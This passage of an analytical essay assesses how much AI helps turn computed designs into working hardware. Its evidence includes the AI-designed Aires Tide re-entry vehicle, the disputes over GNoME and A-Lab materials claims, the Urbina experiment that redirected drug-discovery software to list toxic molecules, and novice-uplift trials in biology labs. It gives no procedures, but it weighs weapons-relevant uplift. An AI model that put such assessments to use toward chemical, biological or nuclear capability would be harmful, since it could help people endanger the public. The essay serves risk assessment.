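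The two sides are partly discussing different problems, since one concerns old warheads and the other new ones. Past tests may well be enough to establish that an old warhead is reliable, even if Gusterson is right that younger designers would be less reliable in judging a new one. Warhead planners have acted as though it matters how far a warhead departs from what has been tested. The Navy preferred Fogbank to a substitute for that reason, and NNSA has said that it will base its new submarine warhead, the W93, on designs it has already tested. Whether simulation can replace tests will matter more if the laboratories move further from those designs. Brandon Williams, the head of NNSA, wrote in War on the Rocks in September 2026 that he wants to be able to field "bespoke nuclear weapons" quickly, and that AI will help to improve warhead designs and discover new materials.

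### Aires Tide

Williams's main example of what AI can do is Aires Tide, an 11-foot-tall cone that carries instruments to measure the heat and vibration a nuclear weapon would experience on its way to a target. It's the clearest public case so far of a government using a commercial language model to help design weapons-related hardware and then flying it, though the cone itself isn't a weapon.

The Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia weapons laboratories developed the vehicle with NNSA's manufacturing site in Kansas City. Engineers gave an AI model the specifications for the vehicle and its payload, and it produced thousands of options. Williams calls it a frontier commercial model, and SIGNAL Media's *Turning the Tide in AI Mechanical Engineering* identifies it as OpenAI's. Simulations on El Capitan, one of the world's fastest supercomputers, narrowed the options. The engineers and the model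 then refined the design over several rounds, and people made the final choice.

Daniel Turner, who led Sandia's part, told SIGNAL Media that his team had connected the AI to the laboratory's existing modelling tools. The AI would run them, compare the results and give the engineer a set of choices. Much of the design's reliability therefore came from programs that the laboratories had calibrated on earlier vehicles. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *AI at LLNL* describes the laboratory's contribution as optimising the payload and providing advanced modelling and simulation.

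NNSA (2026) announced that Aires Tide was "15 times cheaper and seven times faster" than traditional manufacturing. The agency published these figures without the calculation behind them, and its partners' figures don't quite match. Sandia National Laboratories reports in *Aires Tide, a new concept for fast-tracked flight tests* that designing, building and testing several vehicles took five months instead of about two years, which is nearly five times faster. Sandia agrees with NNSA about the cost of the vehicles, while Williams expects perhaps a tenfold saving on each flight test. The figures may differ because they cover different things, such as manufacturing alone or the whole project.

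Even a fivefold gain is large, and faster design can't account for all of it. The team also sped up the physical work by 3D printing the metal body as seven nested pieces in less than six days. Turner said the hard part was getting the many sites to share files.

The five-month figure excludes much of the preparation. According to Williams, an industry team spent most of a year installing the AI model on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos, so that it could run securely. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (2023) had already spent several years developing a way to calculate the forces on re-entry vehicles with little computing power. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Fine-tuning flight testing* describes an earlier flight of a 3D-printed titanium vehicle from the same branch of the Kansas City site. Three national laboratories were behind the project, so it is hard to accept Williams's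 argument that Aires Tide avoided the need for scarce engineering talent because its "principal designer was another machine". He is more convincing when he says elsewhere in the essay that not just anyone can ask an AI for such a vehicle and expect a useful answer.

In May 2026 the team dropped two vehicles from 32,000 feet over a proving ground in Utah. Both flew stably and sent back measurements, and NNSA describes both flights as successful. Sandia says the vehicle it dropped on 19 May was half the size of the full vehicle. SIGNAL Media reports that both were smaller versions released from a balloon, and that the team recovered one.

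The drops tested much gentler conditions than those the vehicle is meant to measure. An object falling from 32,000 feet would reach only about 440 metres a second even without air resistance. Hypersonic flight starts at roughly 1,700 metres a second, and the warhead of a long-range missile travels several times faster than that. Engineers still can't assume that simulations of such conditions are accurate. In October 2025, while the laboratories were beginning work on Aires Tide, NNSA was funding a new university centre as part of a $16 million effort to make these simulations more trustworthy. The University of Utah's *The Tuolumne Supercomputer at LLNL* (2025) explains that some of the temperatures involved are too high to reproduce in a laboratory.

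On the five-level scale, a smaller version of Aires Tide has worked once or twice under mild conditions. Sandia calls it a concept demonstrator that is not meant for production. It is good evidence that AI can save a capable actor time and money on a device similar to those it has built before. It provides much less evidence about new kinds of devices, and almost none about actors without laboratories.

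### How much repeated tests are worth

Two successful drops are also weak evidence of reliability. A vehicle that failed half the time would still pass two tests in a row one time in four. How much a team gains from further attempts depends mainly on why the failures happen.

Suppose that each attempt with some device has a 20 per cent chance of success. If the attempts are independent, as when random differences between copies cause the failures, the chance of at least one success in ten is

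1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 89 per cent

Suppose instead that the design has an 80 per cent chance of containing a fault that makes every copy fail, and that the device always works if the fault is absent. The first attempt still has a 20 per cent chance of success. If nobody detects the fault, the chance of at least one success remains 20 per cent even after a thousand attempts.

Simulated tests share faults in this way. If the program leaves out the bending of the pump's casing, every run has the same error. Ten thousand simulated flights of a drone can average out random gusts of wind, but they can't expose a mistake in the equations they all use. A team can therefore become very confident after a long run of simulated successes, even though the device is no more likely to work.

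Physical tests help with a shared fault only if the team can learn from them. Suppose that each failed test gives it some chance of finding the fault, and that once found, the fault is easy to correct. With r as that chance, the probability of a working device within n tests is

0.2 + 0.8 × (1 − (1 − r)ⁿ⁻¹)

| | Two tests | Ten tests |
|---|---|---|
| Independent failures | 36% | 89% |
| Shared fault that the team never finds | 20% | 20% |
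| Each failure has a 10% chance of revealing the fault | 28% | 69% |
| Each failure has a 30% chance of revealing the fault | 44% | 97% |

These figures are invented, but they help explain why the National Ignition Facility eventually succeeded. Livermore could fail many times, and its instruments recorded enough about each failure for scientists to work out what had gone wrong. A group that can make only two attempts, and has only wreckage to examine, would be near the left-hand column with a low r.

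AI might raise r, because a model that is good at analysing data could suggest what caused a failure. In this example, raising r from 10 to 30 per cent would increase the chance of success from 69 to 97 per cent for a team with ten tests, but only from 28 to 44 per cent for a team with two. Most of the benefit would therefore go to actors who can keep testing. A benchmark that ends when the model hands in its design would not measure this help.

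## From predicted materials and molecules to made ones

One fusion laser and one re-entry vehicle can show that computed designs sometimes work, but not how often. To estimate how often, assessors need a field in which people have tried to build many computed designs and have published their failures. Materials science comes closest, because its researchers have predicted hundreds of thousands of new crystals, tried to make some of them, and argued in print about what they made. Most of the crystals are harmless powders, but making one from a computed structure raises some of the same problems as building a device from a computed design.

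### Six meanings of "a new material"

Someone who announces a new material may have reached any of six steps:

1. Predicted to be stable: according to a calculation, the crystal's atoms could not lower their energy by rearranging themselves into other known crystals.
2. Possible to synthesise: some combination of ingredients, temperature and time would produce the crystal.
3. Made: a laboratory has a sample that contains it.
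4. Correctly identified: the sample contains what the laboratory thinks it contains.
5. New: nobody had made it before.
6. Useful: it does something people want, such as carrying charge inside a battery.

On the five-level scale, a material at either of the first two steps counts as "designed", and a new crystal counts only as "made" even after it has been correctly identified. The scale leaves out identification and novelty because they concern what researchers know about a sample, but they have caused most of the disputes. In Dairaghi's *Move over ChatGPT, here come AI-generated crystals* (2026), Basita Das, a materials scientist at MIT, counts something as a discovery only when she has thought of it, worked out how to make it, made it and validated it.

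### What a stability calculation leaves out

A program judges whether a crystal is stable by comparing its energy with the energies of everything else its atoms could form. Suppose a proposed crystal has an energy of −2.00 electronvolts per atom, while the same atoms arranged as two known crystals would average −2.03. The proposed crystal is 30 millielectronvolts (thousandths of an electronvolt, or meV) per atom above the "convex hull", the boundary formed by the lowest-energy combinations. A crystal on the hull counts as stable.

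This measure is a useful filter but a poor predictor of what a laboratory can make. *Thermodynamic assessment of machine learning models for solid-state synthesis prediction* (Schlesinger, Hjaltason and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier finding that only about half of the materials in the main database of crystals reported from experiments are stable by this measure. Most of the others lie slightly above the hull. So chemists can make many "unstable" crystals, and they also fail to make many "stable" ones, for three main reasons.

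The standard calculation describes a crystal at absolute zero, but chemists often make such materials in a furnace. Heating brings some crystals closer to the hull and moves others away from it.

Another is disorder. Two similar metals in a crystal may each have their own fixed positions, or they may share one set of positions at random. The usual calculations can only handle the fixed arrangement, because they can't put half of one atom and half of another in the same place. But heat favours the random one. If two metals share positions in equal numbers, random mixing lowers the free energy, the quantity that determines stability at a given temperature, by

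kT × ln 2 for each shared position

where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature. At 1,000 °C this comes to about 76 meV. If a quarter of the crystal's atoms are in shared positions, the gain is 19 meV per atom. Suppose that the calculation puts the ordered crystal 10 meV per atom below the disordered one. In the furnace the disordered one would win by 9, and the laboratory might well obtain a material that chemists already knew.

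The third reason is the reaction route. The ingredients may prefer to form something else, and the target, once formed, may react with whatever is left over. Schlesinger and colleagues use a score that combines these effects:

score = w₀ × reaction energy + w₁ × C₁ + w₂ × C₂

C₁ measures how strongly the ingredients favour the best rival product over the target, C₂ measures how readily the target reacts with leftover ingredients, and the w's are weights. A lower score is better. For example, two lanthanum oxides lie almost equally far above the hull, at 31 and 33 meV per atom, but the first scores 102 and the second 40 because the first has much stronger rivals.

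Schlesinger and colleagues took 2,495 successful reactions from the literature and found that 92 per cent scored below 100. They then had an AI system generate 2,673 hypothetical oxides. About 60 per cent were more than 100 meV per atom above the hull, which made them unlikely to be makeable. Of the remaining 1,057, about 60 per cent had no route with a score below 100. That left roughly 420 candidates, or 16 per cent of the 2,673. Schlesinger and colleagues stress that the two limits are rules of thumb. Nobody tried to make the oxides, so the 16 per cent is a prediction, and it applies only to making materials by heating solid ingredients.

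Several groups have trained AI models to predict directly whether chemists can make a crystal. The four that Schlesinger and colleagues examined correctly classify 80 to 90 per cent of the materials that people have made. But a model that classified every material as makeable would score 100 per cent on this test, so researchers also need to check whether the models can identify materials that can't be made. That would require a large record of failed attempts, which chemists rarely publish. When judged against the energy calculations instead, the models generally classified too many materials as makeable.

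### GNoME's 2.2 million crystals

Google DeepMind produced the best-known list of predicted crystals with GNoME, a set of neural networks that estimate a crystal's energy. In *Scaling deep learning for materials discovery*, Merchant, Batzner and colleagues (2023) generated candidates, largely by swapping atoms in known crystals, and used the networks to select the promising ones. They then checked the energies with a slower quantum-mechanical calculation and trained the networks further on the results. For the networks that were given the crystal's structure, the share of candidates that passed this check rose from under 6 per cent to over 80 per cent over six rounds.

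The final figure measures how well a fast calculation agrees with a slow one. The comparison involved no laboratory work, so the figure doesn't show how many of the crystals people could make. When Merchant and colleagues repeated the check with a more accurate method, 84 per cent of the new crystals with two or three elements still came out as stable.

GNoME found 2.2 million structures that were stable compared with the crystals in earlier databases. When the new structures were also compared with one another, 381,000 remained stable. Even those count as stable only until someone finds a more stable competitor. GNoME's discoveries had this effect on at least 5,000 materials previously considered stable.

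Other laboratories had meanwhile made 736 of the structures independently. GNoME's starting data dated from March 2021, and experimental chemists kept publishing new crystals after that, some of which matched its predictions. The 736 are about one in 500 of the 381,000, but that isn't a success rate, because hardly anyone had tried to make the rest. The matches show that GNoME could predict real crystals missing from its starting data. But the chemists who made the 736 probably chose compounds they had reason to think would form, so the matches can't show how many of the others are real.

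Two experimental chemists, Cheetham and Seshadri (2024), went through part of the list by hand in *Artificial Intelligence Driving Materials Discovery*. They looked for compounds that were credible, novel and useful, and found "scant evidence" of any that were all three. Many of the entries placed very similar metals in separate, fixed positions, although in a real sample the metals would almost certainly be mixed across those positions. More than 18,000 entries contained radioactive elements that exist only in minute quantities. Cheetham and Seshadri also objected to the word "materials", because in their field it means compounds with a demonstrated use, and no one had shown a use for these.

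The symmetry of the predicted crystals was another sign that something was wrong. Mixing two metals at random usually makes a crystal more symmetrical, because the metals no longer occupy distinct positions. The four most common symmetry types on GNoME's list made up about a third of the entries, and all four lacked a centre of symmetry. Only one of the 24 most common types among real crystals lacks such a centre, and it accounts for about 1 per cent of those crystals.

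Cheetham and Seshadri also drew ten entries at random from the full list of 384,870 and found a known crystal with a closely related structure for every one. If half the list had been truly new, the chance of drawing ten entries that were not would have been about one in a thousand, so the check nearly rules that out. But if a tenth of the list, more than 38,000 compounds, had been new, the chance would have been 35 per cent. Cheetham and Seshadri expected the list to contain some strikingly novel compounds, and they thought that the overall compositions were credible and the underlying method sound.

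DeepMind told The Register that it stood by all the claims in its paper, according to Silicon Republic. The two sides agree on more than this suggests, because Merchant and colleagues claimed to have found stable structures, which belong to the first of the six steps, while the critics were asking about the second, fifth and sixth. The dispute came from describing the result as an expansion in "stable materials known to humanity", which a reader could easily take to cover all six steps.

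### A-Lab and its correction

Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory built A-Lab to find out how many such predictions a robot could turn into samples. *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023) describes its attempts to make 58 target compounds that calculations had placed on or very near the hull. Software trained on published recipes proposed up to five ways to make each one. Robot arms mixed and heated the powders, then ground up the product. Each compound scatters X-rays in a characteristic pattern, so an X-ray instrument measured the sample's pattern and software compared it with the one expected for the target. If the target made up less than half of the sample, the software used the result to suggest another recipe.

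Szymanski and colleagues reported that A-Lab made 41 of the 58 targets, or 71 per cent, in 17 days. To their knowledge, 52 of the 58 had no previously reported synthesis.

Robert Palgrave, a chemist at University College London, soon raised "very serious problems" on X, as Chemistry World reported. Leslie Schoop of Princeton University then contacted him about a fuller analysis. In *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024) examined 43 products, the original 41 and two that people had obtained by reworking A-Lab's failures, and concluded that none was new. About two thirds were probably known, disordered versions of the targets. In other cases, the X-ray pattern fitted a known compound, or a mixture of known compounds, better than it fitted the target.

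Their criticism of the method is perhaps more important than the count. A-Lab's software looked for evidence that the target was present. Leeman and colleagues argue that anyone who claims a new material must also check whether the starting powders, or any known compound that could have formed from them, would explain the measurement equally well. X-rays are poor at distinguishing ordered from disordered crystals when two metals have similar numbers of electrons, because the patterns are then nearly the same. *Geographic-style maps with a local novelty distance* (2025) independently found close geometric matches in the experimental database for all 43 products within seconds. Two of the matches had exactly the same composition as the product. A close match doesn't prove that a material was already known, because swapping one element can change its properties, but such a check would have given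 a quick warning.

Szymanski and colleagues published a correction in January 2026, according to Dairaghi. After going through the X-ray patterns by hand, they now count 36 of 57 targets as made and four more as inconclusive. The number of failures is still 17, so one of the original successes must have dropped off the list of targets. The corrected article is titled *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials*, whereas the original title ended in "novel materials". In the corrected version, "new" means only that a target was absent from the data used to train A-Lab's recipe software, and a partly disordered version of a target also counts as a success. The summary in the copy on PubMed Central, a public archive, still reports 41 novel compounds from 58 targets.

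A-Lab's success rate therefore depends on what counts as a success:

| What counts as a success | Number | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| The target was made, as first reported | 41 of 58 | 71% |
| As above, adding two targets that people made by reworking samples and excluding three with doubtful calculations | 43 of 55 | 78% |
| The target was made, as corrected | 36 of 57 | 63% |
| As corrected, including the inconclusive cases | 40 of 57 | 70% |
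| A single recipe produced its target, as corrected | about 106 of 353 | 30% |
| The product was new to science, according to Leeman and colleagues | 0 of 43 | 0% |

Szymanski and colleagues say that in each of the 36 confirmed cases, the X-ray pattern can be explained only if the target is present in some form, and that many samples also contain prominent by-products. The two groups still disagree about what some samples contain. But much of the difference between 63 per cent and zero arises because one group asked whether A-Lab had made roughly what the computer specified, while the other asked whether anyone had made it before.

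A weapons team would usually care about the first question. If it needed a material with certain properties, it would be satisfied with a known compound that had them. The disorder might still matter a great deal, because a property calculated for the ordered crystal may not hold for the disordered one. But the zero is important to someone assessing novel weapons, because it means A-Lab's record mostly covers compounds close to those chemists already knew. A-Lab's recipes also worked more often when the target was very similar to a compound in the literature, so its success rate would probably fall for less familiar targets.

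The calculated stability of the targets did not clearly predict which ones A-Lab would make. Stability may still be a useful predictor, because Szymanski and colleagues had chosen only targets with excellent stability figures, which left little variation to compare. Similarly, if every leading AI model scores above 90 per cent on a research benchmark, the scores may no longer distinguish models that would help in a workshop from those that would not.

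The failures also tended to share a cause. A-Lab tried about six recipes per target, and 30 per cent of its recipes worked. If each recipe had an independent 30 per cent chance of working, six recipes would produce a given target about 88 per cent of the time. A-Lab made 63 per cent of its targets, or 70 per cent counting the inconclusive cases, which suggests that some targets could not be made with any recipe the lab could try. Szymanski and colleagues attributed 11 of the 17 failures to reactions that were too slow. When people reground some of the failed samples and heated them to higher temperatures, two more targets formed. Chemists do this routinely, but A-Lab's software did not include it as an option.

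Doubtful calculations affected only three targets, so most of the computer-predicted crystals seemed possible, and the difficulty was mostly in making them. Szymanski and colleagues had made this easier by leaving out any target they expected to react with air or moisture.

### Materials that people made and measured

No result from GNoME or A-Lab shows that a material did something useful. Some other projects have gone further, though usually with far fewer materials.

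Joseph Montoya of the Toyota Research Institute led a team that used AI to screen many possible oxides, using about $2.50 of electricity per compound identified. According to Dairaghi, the team removed those with rare or toxic elements, selected six finalists and reported one new crystal. The team's paper, *How the AI-assisted discovery and synthesis of a ternary oxide* (2024), concludes that discovery with AI is possible, but that people and AI should each do the work they are better at. A group led from Singapore searched the same class of compounds in 2025 and made two.

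Microsoft's MatterGen, also published in 2025, generates designs for crystals meant to have a property the user specifies. Chemists made one of these crystals and measured the property. This goes further than making a powder and identifying it, but one example can't show how often such designs would succeed.

Projects that let the AI learn from experiments have produced more. Chip.pl's *Naukowcy mają sześć nowych stopów do druku 3D. Wymyślił im je komputer* (2026) describes an automated laboratory run by Yu Zou's team, which looked for alloys of three metals that could be 3D printed for jet engines and power stations. Software chose a mixture, machines made and tested a sample, and the result guided the next choice. The laboratory identified six promising new alloys within weeks. One kept its hardness at high temperature about 4.5 per cent better than a widely used commercial alloy, despite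 containing far fewer elements.

This is a real physical result, but it is weak evidence that a score on computer-only tasks predicts success. The team used this method because no data existed for entirely new alloys, so the software depended on data from the furnace. Researchers at North Carolina State University and Brown University described a similar system, an automated laboratory called PoLARIS, in May 2026. After people had chosen the ingredients and the goal, it ran 120 experiments in 12 hours to make a light-emitting material brighter. Asharq Al-Awsat's *حين يختار المختبر تجربته التالية… الذكاء الاصطناعي يدخل صميم الاكتشاف* (2026) adds that software can now suggest materials faster than laboratories can test them.

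Chemists at Washington University in St. Louis trained language models on about 4,000 published changes to a family of porous crystals and, in simulations, found ten candidates that should collect water from air better than the best existing comparable materials. Zhiling Zheng, who led the work, says in WashU's *Some assembly required, with machine learning* (2026) that most bench chemists are more interested in making materials than in predicting their structures.

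Even carrying out a finished plan can be difficult. Pacific Northwest National Laboratory built an AI system called AutoLabs that turns a chemist's request into instructions for a laboratory robot. According to R&D World's *PNNL's self-correcting AI AutoLabs still needs an expert in the loop* (2026), the instructions for four of five test experiments loaded every time, but the robot fully carried out only two of the five. Testing only whether the instructions loaded would have made the system look much more capable. The study covered one robot in one laboratory, so results might differ on other equipment.

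OpenAI and the company Molecule.one announced a more successful case in 2026. They say their system, which combined a language model, a specialised chemistry AI and an automated laboratory, improved an existing reaction that medicinal chemists use but find unreliable. R&D World reports that human chemists then repeated representative reactions by hand, which is a useful check because the original results came from very small samples.

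A sample that performs well is still far from a product. Radical AI, a New York company whose chief scientist, Gerbrand Ceder, also helps lead A-Lab, can make and examine more than 25 alloys a day. But its chief executive, Joseph Krause, says in Rock-Torcivia's *How Radical AI is building a self-driving materials lab* (2026) that "the biggest bottleneck in materials science is always processing and manufacturing". The industry typically takes 10 to 20 years to bring a material into use, mostly because of that stage, which Radical AI has not yet reached. Krause hopes to automate it too, so he has no obvious motive to exaggerate how much work remains.

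Rock-Torcivia's article also credits a market-research company with the finding that researchers who use AI discover 44 per cent more materials. The same figure was the headline result of a widely reported economics paper by a doctoral student at MIT. In May 2025 MIT announced that it had no confidence in the paper's data or findings. The figure is therefore not evidence of the size of the true effect, which could be larger or smaller.

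### Forty thousand predicted molecules

The best-known experiment on AI and chemical weapons raises a similar problem of interpretation. Fabio Urbina and colleagues at a small American drug-discovery company had software that proposed new medicines and avoided molecules it predicted to be toxic. For a Swiss conference on technology and arms control, they explored how someone could misuse it to seek toxic molecules instead. *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (2022) reports that within hours the software listed some 40,000 molecules it predicted to be highly toxic, none of which the researchers made.

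The experiment showed that a tool built for a good purpose could quickly produce a dangerous-looking list with little extra work. The list included some known chemical weapons that were not in the training data. Like GNoME's 736 matches, these molecules show that the software could find real examples, but they do not show how many of the other entries were right.

That share could be very small even if the software were fairly accurate. In an invented example, a program examines a million molecules, of which 1,000 have some rare property. It correctly identifies 90 per cent of those and wrongly accepts 5 per cent of the others. Its list then contains 900 correct entries and 49,950 false ones, so fewer than 2 per cent are correct. When a property is rare, the length of the list depends mostly on how many candidates the program examined. Materials scientists can estimate the share of correct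 entries by making a sample of the listed materials, as A-Lab did, but no responsible laboratory would run that test on toxic molecules.

Urbina and colleagues did not assess whether anyone could synthesise the molecules either, so their list is at about the same point on the six steps as a stability prediction, or perhaps a little lower. The later steps would also be different, because a molecule can be extremely toxic and still be useless as a weapon, for instance if it breaks down in storage.

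The list could still be dangerous, because an attacker needs only one molecule that works, and even 2 per cent of 40,000 is 800. But finding those 800 would take a laboratory, skilled chemists and a great deal of dangerous testing. A small group would have little reason to attempt that when chemists have known of highly toxic substances for more than a century. A state with its own laboratories could get more out of such a list, though its chemists could also draw up a shorter one.

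## Trials of AI help at the computer and in the laboratory

A program that lists 40,000 molecules shows what software can propose, but not how much further a person would get by using it. Measuring that requires a trial in which some people have an AI system and others don't. Most controlled trials relevant to weapons are in biology, where AI companies and governments consider the danger especially pressing. Biologists can also run such trials fairly safely, because they can use a harmless virus in place of a dangerous one.

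The results may not carry over to other weapons. Cells can die for reasons a beginner can't see, and an experiment may take days to fail, while a badly built drone crashes straight away. But a biology trial can give every participant standard materials, whereas people building a new machine may have to make its parts themselves. Most participants have also been novices, so the trials are weak evidence about capable actors.

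### Novices at the computer

In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), Zhang, Knight and colleagues tested 57 people with little or no experience of complex biological experiments on eight sets of biology tasks. Ten, from subjects such as English and philosophy, answered written questions over two months, using language models for some tasks and only the internet for others. The other 47 had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program. Each usually did one long task, and the researchers randomly assigned them to work with or without models. Participants working with models could use several, including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. Participants had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks.

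The headline result, that novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate (95 per cent confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), is an odds ratio. The odds of a correct answer rose from 1:19 to roughly 1:5, while accuracy rose about three and a half times, from about 5 per cent to just over 17 per cent. That is a large effect, though novices with models still got more than four answers in five wrong.

On a test of virology troubleshooting, novices averaged 28 per cent with AI models and 5 per cent without, while experts without AI averaged 22 per cent. Novices with models beat the experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores. The experts had 15 to 30 minutes for each question, so they might have done better with more time.

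The models often scored higher alone than novices did with their help. On a test of molecular biology, the best model alone scored 49 per cent, experts 33 and novices with models 25. The novices must have rejected some correct answers or failed to get them from the models. Novices who deferred more to the models tended to score higher.

In a long virology design exercise, models made no clear difference. Novices scored 58 per cent without them and 53 per cent with them. Zhang and colleagues suspect this was because they gave everyone the key scientific paper, so nobody had to find it. The result is hard to interpret because they also accidentally left out part of the instructions, and models sometimes refused to answer. But if their explanation is right, models help less when somebody already has the right source, as a specialist usually would.

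Only ten people supplied the answers for six of the eight task sets, so the figure is less certain than its precision suggests. Participants knew whether they were using a model, and a few found some of the test questions online. The test was written, and nobody handled a sample. When people in the model group said they were completely certain, they were right only about 45 per cent of the time, compared with 35 per cent in the other group. In a laboratory, a confident mistake could waste a week of work.

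### Novices at the bench

When models began to outscore virologists on written questions, that raised the question of whether a novice could use one to do laboratory work they couldn't otherwise do. An organiser of the main trial on this question, writing for the research organisation METR (2026), recalls that nobody knew in early 2025. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the trial's results.

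The trial had 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, with no more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. Random assignment gave 77 of them access to language models and the internet, and the other 76 access to the internet alone. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants had 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory. They received safety training and a short course on using language models, but no instruction in laboratory techniques. Three of the five tasks formed a core sequence: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. The staff who judged the results didn't know who had used a model.

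Four people with models completed the core sequence, and five without. Both groups did much worse than anyone had expected.

| Completing the core sequence | With models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Assumed by the organisers when planning the trial | 40.4% | 18.8% |
| Forecast by specialists and people with a record of accurate forecasting | 27.0% | 12.0% |
| Actual result | 5.2% | 6.6% |

Only nine participants finished, too few to show whether models helped. The model group's completion rate was 0.79 times the other group's, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with models cutting a novice's chances by three quarters or more than doubling them. Two more finishers in the model group would have put it ahead. Hong and colleagues calculate that, with completion this rare, the trial had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling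 of the odds of success, and a 73 per cent chance of detecting a tripling.

The results for separate tasks are a little more informative. Among people with models, 68.8 per cent grew cells to the required standard, compared with 55.3 per cent of those without. If models made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large in their favour about 6 per cent of the time. The model group also reached the standard about six days sooner.

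After seeing how few people had finished, Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks in one analysis. It suggests that models make a novice 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind. The 95 per cent interval is 0.74 to 2.62, which includes both no effect and a doubling. The analysis puts the probability of some benefit at 85.5 per cent. This is only weak evidence of a modest benefit, because the researchers hadn't planned the analysis and three of the five tasks had few successes.

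A gain of that size could still matter over many attempts. If a hundred independent groups each had a 1 per cent chance of success, it would raise the chance that at least one succeeds from 63 to 76 per cent.

People with models were ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. More of them might have finished if they had had longer than eight weeks, or they might have got stuck at the same hard step as everyone else. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Over the weeks, the model group's opinion of the models fell, while the group without models grew more convinced that models would have helped.

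The trial was easier than a real project in some ways, because participants didn't have to buy materials, set up a laboratory or combine the separate tasks. But it was harder in others, because they couldn't ask an expert or study at home, as a determined person would.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has reached a more worrying conclusion. According to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*, AISI's internal studies found that novices with a language model can succeed at hard laboratory tasks, and that models help more with troubleshooting than experts with doctorates do. AISI also found that models make a non-expert almost five times as likely to write a feasible plan for recreating a virus. The computer study also found a large effect on planning. The novices' success at laboratory tasks does not by itself show that the models helped,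 since more than half of the internet-only group in Hong's trial learned to grow cells without one. Still, AISI's findings are a reason not to treat a single trial with nine finishers as conclusive.

Hong's participants used models from mid-2025, and GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 became available partway through the trial. No comparable bench trial with models from 2026 seems to be public. The best evidence on physical uplift therefore comes from models more than a year older than those people now use. Hong and colleagues also warn against reading their result as a worst case.

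### Two teams and a robot dog

Outside biology, the nearest equivalent is a one-day experiment from August 2025, described in Anthropic's *Project Fetch* (2025). Eight of the company's researchers, none of them robotics experts, tried to make four-legged robots fetch a beach ball. The organisers split them at random into two teams of four and let only one team use Claude. That team completed seven of the eight tasks, and the other team completed six. On the tasks that both completed, the team with Claude took about half as long.

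Claude helped most with connecting a laptop to the robot and its sensors. Some of the information online was wrong, and it misled the team without Claude into giving up on the easiest method. The organisers eventually gave that team a hint. But the team without Claude was quicker at writing a program to steer the robot and at working out where the robot was. The team with Claude wrote about nine times as much code, part of it for side projects. It also taught its robot to recognise a green ball, but this stopped working when the ball was placed on green artificial grass.

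A trial this small proves very little. One of two competing teams will usually finish ahead even if their tools make no difference, and half the time it will be the team with the AI. With one team on each side, nobody can separate the effect of Claude from the effect of those four people. The participants also used Claude every day at work, so losing it probably disoriented them more than it would have other people, which would inflate Claude's measured benefit. The hint worked in the opposite direction. Anthropic acknowledges most of these limits.

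In August 2025 Claude Opus 4.1 could not do the tasks alone and got stuck connecting to the robot. In a follow-up, Ilie, Freeman and Troy (2026), in *Project Fetch*, gave them to Claude Opus 4.7, while a researcher only plugged in the laptop, entered the instructions and approved commands. Opus 4.7 took an average of 9 minutes 35 seconds over three trials to do four of the tasks. The same four had taken 181 minutes for the team with Claude and 361 minutes for the team without it.

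It still couldn't fetch the ball. It could place the robot behind the ball but pushed too clumsily to bring it back. People using a hand controller had managed this with some practice. A researcher with more robotics experience also programmed the robot to fetch, so the task was possible.

The change from one Claude model to the next is better evidence than the race between the teams, because the robot and the tasks stayed the same. Ilie and colleagues add that Anthropic had made no concerted effort to improve its models at robotics. General progress in AI therefore carried over to work with hardware, at least to the parts that consist of writing code. But the robot was a working commercial product, and a team building a new weapon would have a working device only after fabrication and testing.

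### Tests built from laboratory records

Trials with people are slow, and few laboratories would let an untested AI system operate delicate equipment. Some researchers have therefore built computer tests from measurements that people had already made in real laboratories.

*Evaluating Instrument-Centered AI Agents for Table-Top Science Experiments* (Cai, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes Q-DevBench, a set of 37 tasks based on real experiments on materials such as superconductors. An AI agent sends commands to a virtual instrument, which replays readings from the real one and interpolates to fill gaps. Ten combinations of model and software each tried every task five times, and the average score was 1.89 out of 4.

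The agents met 70 to 83 per cent of the criteria for taking measurements but only 28 to 46 per cent of those for analysing them, although one might expect them to do better at analysis, which is pure computer work. When Cai and colleagues gave the agents clean data and asked only for the analysis, scores rose by 26 percentage points on average, closing about two thirds of the gap. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, went from 46 to 79 per cent. The agents could do much of the analysis on its own but did it worse in the middle of a longer job, so a benchmark of separate analysis questions would have overstated how well they would do in a whole experiment.

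Scores also depended on the choice of tasks. The average rose from 1.88 to 3.07 when software generated new tasks from published papers, probably because these tasks were narrower than the ones physicists had written.

*TwinLab-Bench* (Wan and Zhu, 2026) goes further and lets the agent design its own experiments. Wan and Zhu took records from real laboratories and cut each off where an important question was still open. The agent receives the record up to that point and has a limited budget for further experiments. A second AI system, which has the full record, works out what the laboratory would have observed, and a third compares the agent's final report with what the laboratory later found. In one of the 52 tasks, a reading that seemed to come from protein in cells actually came from soap in the surrounding liquid.

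The best model, Claude Fable 5.2, averaged 45.0 out of 100. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 40.2, and the rest scored between 5.4 and 31.7. A report that falls short on any core point scores zero. Repeating the route that led to the right answer scores 97.8, but that route benefits from hindsight, so this score doesn't show how well human scientists would do from the same starting point.

The most common mistake in Opus 5.5's decisions was accepting an explanation without running a test that could have ruled it out. Critics had made a similar complaint about A-Lab's software. A team that relied on such an agent to diagnose a failed prototype would sometimes fix the wrong fault.

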